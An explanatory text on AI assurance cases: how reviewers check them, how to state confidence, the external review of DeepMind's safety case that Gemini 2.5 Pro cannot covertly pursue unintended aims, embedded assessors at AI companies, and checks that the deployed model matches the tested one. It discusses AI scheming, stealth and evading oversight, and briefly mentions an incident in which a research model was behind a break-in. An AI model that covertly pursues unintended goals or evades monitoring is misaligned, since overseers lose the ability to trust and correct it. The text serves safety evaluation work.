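Retiring a frontier model can be harder because developers may have used it to produce training data for other models or to grade their answers. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) reports that OpenAI's September guidelines call for a training process in which staff can easily trace every such use of a misaligned model. If developers find a fault after retiring the model, they can then identify which later models it may have affected and reopen those models' assurance cases.

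## Reviewing a case and judging confidence in it

The people who write and update an assurance case usually hope its conclusion is true. The supplier wants to sell the referral tool, and the hospital's project team has spent months on the pilot. Both are likely to notice good results more readily than gaps in their own reasoning, a tendency called *confirmation bias*. Reviewers who took no part in the work can correct for it, especially if they set out to show that the system is not safe enough to use.

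### A procedure for reviewers

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends steps that suit most assurance cases. Suppose the hospital asks a statistician and a doctor from elsewhere to review its case. They could proceed like this:

1. *Fix the scope and criticality.* The reviewers write down which decision the case supports, which system it covers and what it excludes. They also rate its *criticality* by severity, exposure and controllability, much as carmakers rate hazards under ISO 26262. A delayed referral can cost a life, so they should demand strong evidence even though a nurse checks the letters.
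2. *Check the logic.* At each step, they assume that the smaller claims are true and ask whether the larger claim could still be false.
3. *List the defeaters.* They record each specific doubt, the hospital's reply and whether the reply settles it.
4. *Test the theory behind each step.* They look for situations in which the general reasoning has failed, and read the sources that the hospital cites for it.
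5. *Weigh the evidence.* They ask how likely each result would have been if the claim were false.
6. *Write a counter-case.* They build the best argument they can that the case does not justify its conclusion.
7. *State the residual risk.* They estimate the likelihood and consequences of every doubt that remains, and say whether they would accept it.

Defeaters come in two kinds. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to think a claim is false. In Claim 1.1, the hospital lists three ways the tool can delay an urgent referral (missed letters, unread flags and breakdowns). The doctor might point out a fourth. If the tool wrongly flags 1,920 routine letters a year, those patients could fill the urgent appointments, and a correctly flagged patient would have to wait. The hospital would need to add this hazard and set a limit for it.

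An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim. If the reviewers discovered that the supplier had a copy of the 1,000 test letters, the test would no longer be a good reason to think that the tool misses fewer than 2% of urgent letters, although the claim might still be true.

The statistician might write this counter-case, using the hospital's illustrative figures:

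- **Counter-claim.** The evidence does not show that the tool delays at most 10 urgent referrals a year.
  - *Argument:* calculation from the hospital's own results. The tool missed 1.2% of urgent letters in the test, which would be about 19 a year. Readers who saw the "not flagged" label found only half of such letters, which leaves 9.6 delays. The case allows two more for unread flags and breakdowns, so the total could reach 11.6.
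  - *Evidence:* the test report and the study of the label.

Two is a limit and the true number may be lower, so this doesn't prove that the tool is unsafe. But the hospital now knows what to fix. If hiding the label raised the catch rate to 80%, the total would fall to about six. OpenAI's internal dissenting reports have a similar purpose.

### Assurance 2.0

*Assurance 2.0* is Bloomfield and Rushby's version of Claims-Arguments-Evidence. It aims for an *indefeasible* justification, meaning that the people making the case have considered objections so thoroughly that any remaining doubts are far-fetched or would not change the decision even if true.

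Reviewers judge the case from three perspectives. From the positive perspective, they decide whether the argument is sound, yes or no. The evidence must be weighty enough to justify accepting each lowest-level claim, and every step above those claims must follow logically. This confines uncertainty to the evidence and to doubts openly recorded in the case, rather than allowing a little at every step.

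The negative perspective covers defeaters, which authors should look for as they write. Authors record the defeaters they have resolved so that reviewers needn't repeat the work.

The third perspective is residual doubt. Engineers may design a spacecraft to tolerate two faults and have good evidence that this is enough for any expected mission, but a third fault could still occur. They estimate how likely that is and how bad it would be, so that someone can decide whether to accept the risk.

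Assurance 2.0 also keeps specialist reasoning out of the main argument. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss an example by the safety researcher Michael Holloway, in which a teenager asks his father whether a friend, Tim, may drive him to a game. Holloway's argument that Tim is a safe driver covers Tim's licence, accident record, reputation and current state of mind. The father cannot easily judge whether these are the right topics. Bloomfield and Rushby would have experts on young drivers settle that in a separate document, called a *theory*. The case would then argue only that the theory is credible and that it applies to Tim.

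Reviewers finish with a *sentencing statement*, which sets out how they understand the system, what they think of the case and whether they would allow the system to be used.

The standard is demanding, and people can disagree about which doubts are credible. It is especially hard to meet for AI because there are few accepted theories of why a test supports a claim. Engineers can cite decades of work on why a certain kind of test suits aircraft software, but there is no equally established account of when a language model's good behaviour in tests will continue in use. An author therefore has to defend that step from scratch or leave it as a residual doubt.

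### The review of DeepMind's case

Google DeepMind's safety case concerned its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The top claim was that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The argument had two parts:

- To cause such harm, a model would need both *situational awareness*, which is knowledge of itself and its surroundings, and the stealth of the most capable people.
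- Tests showed that the model lacked at least one of these.

If both parts are true, the conclusion follows.

Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, or about four person-months altogether. They had experience in system safety, AI governance, machine learning and AI evaluation between them, although some had never worked on a safety case. DeepMind clarified the top claim before the reviewers began and could comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise, the reviewers relied on published documents.

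The reviewers first had trouble establishing what DeepMind was claiming, because the case did not define "severe harm". In another paper, DeepMind had described severe harms as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers objected that, until society agrees on a threshold, a developer has to say which harms its own case covers. To continue the review, they set the threshold at losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

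The case was also unclear about its setting, "internal deployment", which could mean use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, some of whom run Search, Android and Gmail. The reviewers could not tell which teams would use the model, for what, or who would oversee them. They rated the criticality as high because the harm in question was severe, exposure could be broad and human control was uncertain.

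They then tested the theory that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. DeepMind had supported it with the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers found two counter-examples:

- On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The reviewers cite estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone.
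- On 1 August 2012, a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. The firm lost more than $460 million.

In both the CrowdStrike and Knight Capital cases, a change reached a powerful system and the ordinary checks failed to stop it, without anyone having to hide anything. CrowdStrike is the better counter-example, because Knight Capital's loss was less than half the reviewers' $1 billion threshold. The two cases refute the claim as DeepMind worded it, but both were accidents, so a narrower claim about deliberate sabotage might still hold.

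DeepMind had labelled its support for the claim about people as "threat modelling and examples". The reviewers found only a short comparison between AI systems and employees, with no worked examples or formal modelling. They considered the comparison an intuitive analogy rather than evidence.

The reviewers weighed the test results by asking whether the tests measured the ability in question, whether the model clearly did badly on them, and whether the result would carry over to real use. They found moderate support for the narrow claims that the model did not reliably show either ability on DeepMind's tests, but only weak support for the claims that mattered to the decision, that the model lacked these abilities in deployment.

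DeepMind had listed some defeaters but still expected the case to hold for the near future. It did not estimate the remaining risks or explain why they were acceptable. The reviewers also wanted to know which observations would make the case invalid, since developers are likely to increase situational awareness to make products more useful.

Besides the counter-case about the tests, described earlier, the reviewers wrote two others. In the one about human oversight, they argued that an AI system is too different from an employee for the comparison to hold, because it works faster and produces more than people can check. In the one about organisational evidence, they argued that product tests cannot justify a high-stakes deployment without evidence about the organisation and its working methods, which aviation and nuclear regulators expect.

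The reviewers also praised DeepMind's case for its clear claim and structure, its thoughtful tests and the decision to make those tests public. They found DeepMind unusually open about possible defeaters of the case, and they attributed the gaps to the state of the field rather than to DeepMind in particular.

The reviewers could not establish whether DeepMind had used the case to approve a deployment or had written it as research, but they judged it by the standard for a deployment decision. Some of the gaps they found would matter much less in a research paper. Bloomfield co-wrote the review and had developed Assurance 2.0 with Rushby, so the criticisms that the case breaks that method's rules are less independent than the counter-examples.

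The team members had already noticed many of the doubts when they first read the case separately, and the more experienced members noticed more of them. Before committing months to a full review, other organisations could likewise have several people each read a case alone for a day or two, combine their notes and ask the developer for whatever is missing.

### Three ways to express confidence

Reviewers can state their confidence in words, as the DeepMind team did with a scale from "strong confirmation" to "disconfirmation". Words avoid false precision, but one reader may take "moderate" to mean 60% and another 85%.

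A second way to judge confidence is to give each lowest-level claim a probability, then use those to calculate the probability of each claim above them, up to the top claim.

The third approach is to count the doubts that a team has eliminated. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein, of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, developed it as *eliminative argumentation*. If a team identifies nine reasons why a claim might be false and rules out seven, it reports seven out of nine. This directs attention to the two that remain. However, the score counts trivial and fatal doubts equally. It also rewards teams for looking less hard, since a team that thought of only two doubts and eliminated both would report a perfect result.

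### Why multiplying confidences misleads

Suppose the hospital's reviewers have 90% confidence in each of Claims 1.1 to 1.4, all of which must be true for the argument to succeed. Multiplying gives:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 66%

That is correct only if the four doubts are independent. If they all come from one source, such as an unreliable log, the claims could all be true or all be false, and the answer would be 90%. If at most one of the doubts could prove right, it would be 1 − (4 × 0.1), or 60%. The same four judgements therefore fit any figure from 60% to 90%.

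A more dangerous mistake arises when several tests support the same claim, because multiplying then exaggerates confidence. Suppose each of three tests has a 10% chance of passing a tool that misses too many urgent letters. If the tests were independent, a bad tool would pass all three only 0.1% of the time. But all three rely on the consultants' labels. Suppose half of each test's 10% comes from a 5% chance that the labels are faulty in a way that lets a bad tool pass everything. With sound labels, each test would pass a bad tool about 5.26% of the time, so the chance of three passes is:

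0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0526³ = 5.01%

That is about 50 times the first answer. Suppose also that the reviewers first thought the tool equally likely to be good or bad, and that a good tool would always pass. After three passes, the chance that the tool is bad would be 4.8% rather than 0.1%. A fourth test with the same labels would hardly change this figure, but comparing the labels with patients' later diagnoses could change it a lot.

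### For and against a single figure

Expressing confidence as a single figure has advantages. The hospital's medical director has to weigh the tool's benefits against its risks, and "fairly confident" is hard to use in that comparison. Someone who writes "95%" also gives critics something definite to dispute. Over many cases, people can check whether claims given 95% confidence turn out to be true about 95% of the time.

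The objections are stronger when the stakes are high. The DeepMind reviewers left numerical estimates out of their main findings because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. They also disagreed with DeepMind mainly about what the tests measured, which no formula for combining the results could settle. In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined published methods for calculating confidence in assurance arguments and showed that the methods could give implausible answers. They called for more validation before anyone used the methods in decisions about critical systems.

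A reader also can't tell from a single figure what to do next. Suppose two cases each deserve 90% confidence. In the first, the doubt comes from dozens of small uncertainties about sampling. In the second, it comes from a 10% chance that the supplier tested a different version of the model. Someone could perhaps resolve the second doubt in an afternoon, but a reader who saw only "90%" would not know that.

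Bloomfield and Rushby hold that confidence cannot be reduced to one measurement. They calculate probabilities only after a case has passed the check for soundness, mainly for less critical systems and residual doubts. This is the right order, because a probability does not make up for a missing step in the argument. A reviewer who gives a figure should state it as a range, name the weakest step and say which doubts share a cause.

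### What is known about whether assurance cases work

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the aircraft for the Ministry of Defence, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". Preparing it had been the best opportunity to find the design flaws that led to the fire. But the people involved assumed the aircraft was safe because it had been in service for decades, and BAE Systems handed over its work with about 40% of the hazards still open.

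Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and clearer, and renaming them "risk cases" so that authors would not start by assuming safety. The Nimrod accident is still strong evidence that an obvious danger can remain despite a long safety case and a nominally independent adviser.

Better evidence on whether assurance cases work is hard to obtain, because accidents are rare and nobody builds the same aircraft with and without a case to compare the results. For a 2017 report to NASA, David Rinehart, John Knight and Jonathan Rowanhill surveyed more than 50 sources and interviewed practitioners. They identified seven claimed benefits of assurance cases and set out the evidence for and against each. The report is useful for understanding how a case might help, but practitioners' experience cannot show how many accidents assurance cases prevent.

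The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has objected that safety cases can harm reasoning. When a company must produce a case before it can release a model, employees know which conclusion their managers need, so they may collect reasons for it and persuade themselves that it is true. An employee who thinks the risk is 5% may find it easier to help argue that the model is safe than to write down that estimate.

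One reply is to write a *risk report* instead, in which a company estimates how large the risk is and may conclude that it is high. Anthropic publishes such reports. Another is to make opposing arguments part of the process by recording defeaters and counter-cases. Defenders can also point out that companies will form a view about safety whether or not they write it down, and that outsiders can correct the reasoning only if they can see it.

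These replies reduce the danger but do not remove it, since the estimate in a risk report can also drift towards a convenient number. Much depends on whether a case can fail. If a company has never delayed or changed a release because of a case, readers have good reason to suspect that its cases are advocacy.

### Language models as reviewers

Long cases also exhaust their reviewers. The safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could help. They gave four models four published cases from medicine, driving and computing. The models judged whether each argument was understandable, correctly drawn, complete and able to withstand criticism. Three styles of instruction and five repetitions brought the total to 960 reviews.

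The models gave similar average scores, rating the cases as moderately correct, but seldom agreed about individual cases. Agreement was below zero in 9 of 12 comparisons and never above 0.15, where zero is the level expected by chance. A buyer would therefore have learned little from only one model's score.

Specific comments were more useful. In a case for a pump that gives patients painkillers, DeepSeek-R1 correctly reported that nothing supported the claim that the designers had dealt with overdoses. Gemini 2.0 Flash reported this too, but wrongly added that a second claim with the same label lacked support. All four models sometimes reported problems that did not exist or missed unfinished parts of the argument. They also criticised evidence in documents they had not been given.

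Yu and colleagues concluded that people still had to refine the reviews. The experiment had no agreed list of true flaws to score against, and one assessor rated all the output. The error rates are also out of date, because the models date from 2024 and early 2025 and current ones are far more capable. A newer model could still make mistakes if it lacked the supporting documents. For now, a language model is a good extra first reader. The hospital could ask several models to suggest defeaters and have its reviewers check each suggestion, without relying on any model to approve the case.

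### Reviewers inside the companies

Apart from the legal powers described earlier, outsiders depend on the access developers choose to give them. The DeepMind reviewers saw only public documents. METR has seen more in its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. For a 2025 pilot, it received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees.

A later review shows why this access matters. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the risk that AI will speed up AI development. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's public report described the acceleration of its research as "not yet by a factor of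 2", so readers could not have known how close the judgement was. In the private version, the company's central estimate was just below two, and it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator.

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's review. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the review's findings depended significantly on the redacted information. That disclosure protects readers from being misled about the conclusion, but they still cannot check the evidence.

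Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving access similar to an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the company can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

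OpenAI followed in November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's first *embedded assessors*, outside researchers who work inside the company. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months examining models during training, evaluation and internal use. OpenAI has agreed to let them publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work.

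Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out narrower terms:

- The pilot lasts six weeks, and OpenAI approves the staff who take part.
- Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.
- OpenAI decides on requests for further access, and Transluce will report which ones it refused.
- OpenAI can ask for redactions of non-public information, and Transluce can say if these significantly affected its conclusions.
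- Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full findings.

The restriction on internal models is the most serious. Under these terms, a finding about a research model like the one behind the Hugging Face break-in would reach the board committee but not the public. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught that incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Outsiders therefore need access to internal models, and the public needs at least a summary of what those outsiders find.

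NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports other complaints. OpenAI's chief executive had promised "employee-like access", but Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

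Von Arx makes a good point about conversations. Employees can tell reviewers what they failed to ask, while documents can answer only the questions reviewers think of. But a company that approves each conversation can find out who raised a concern.

Developers can have legitimate reasons to delay publication of an assessor's findings. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the company's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication. This protects the public when the problem is a security flaw. The delay should have a fixed end, because a developer could otherwise postpone an embarrassing report for as long as the repair remained unfinished.

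Access is also more useful when reviewers have something definite to check. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) warns that discussion of verification is ahead of the science, because AI companies do not usually make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building assessments around such claims. An assurance case would supply these claims and the reasoning that connects them to the evidence.

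Reviewers' independence depends on who selects them as well as on what they may publish. Anthropic's criteria exclude evaluators who hold equity in the company they assess, but a developer could still choose a lenient evaluator. At the hospital, the medical director should appoint the reviewers and agree their fee before they start, with no input from the supplier on either decision.

### Confirming that the tested system is the one in use

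Even a reviewer with excellent access may examine a different system from the one customers receive. To check, reviewers can calculate a *cryptographic hash* of the model, its instructions and its safeguards during the test, then compare it with the hash of the files on the live servers. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character. Some computer chips can also sign a statement about which software they have loaded, so reviewers needn't rely only on the company's word.

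Even if the files that assessors inspect match the approved model, the company could answer some customers with a different model on another server. Assessors should therefore also send test questions through ordinary customer accounts that the developer cannot trace to them. If a different model answered a random 1% of requests, 300 questions would have a 95% chance of reaching it at least once, but the assessors would still have to recognise it from its answers.

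Statistical tests can help reviewers check whether a service runs the same model that was tested. In 2024 Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin compared answers from 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models with answers from the versions Meta had published. The answers differed measurably at 11 of the services. Providers may have had harmless reasons, such as compressing a model to cut costs, but test results for the published versions would not automatically apply to those services.

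For a closed model, assessors can save a set of answers during the evaluation and use them for the same comparison later. The hospital's daily run of 200 old letters works this way, provided the first stored answers come from the version that passed the tests. To check the safeguards, assessors can send requests that the system should block, again from ordinary accounts. None of this works for a model that a company uses only internally, because outsiders have no account. Somebody independent has to be able to inspect the company's servers and logs instead.
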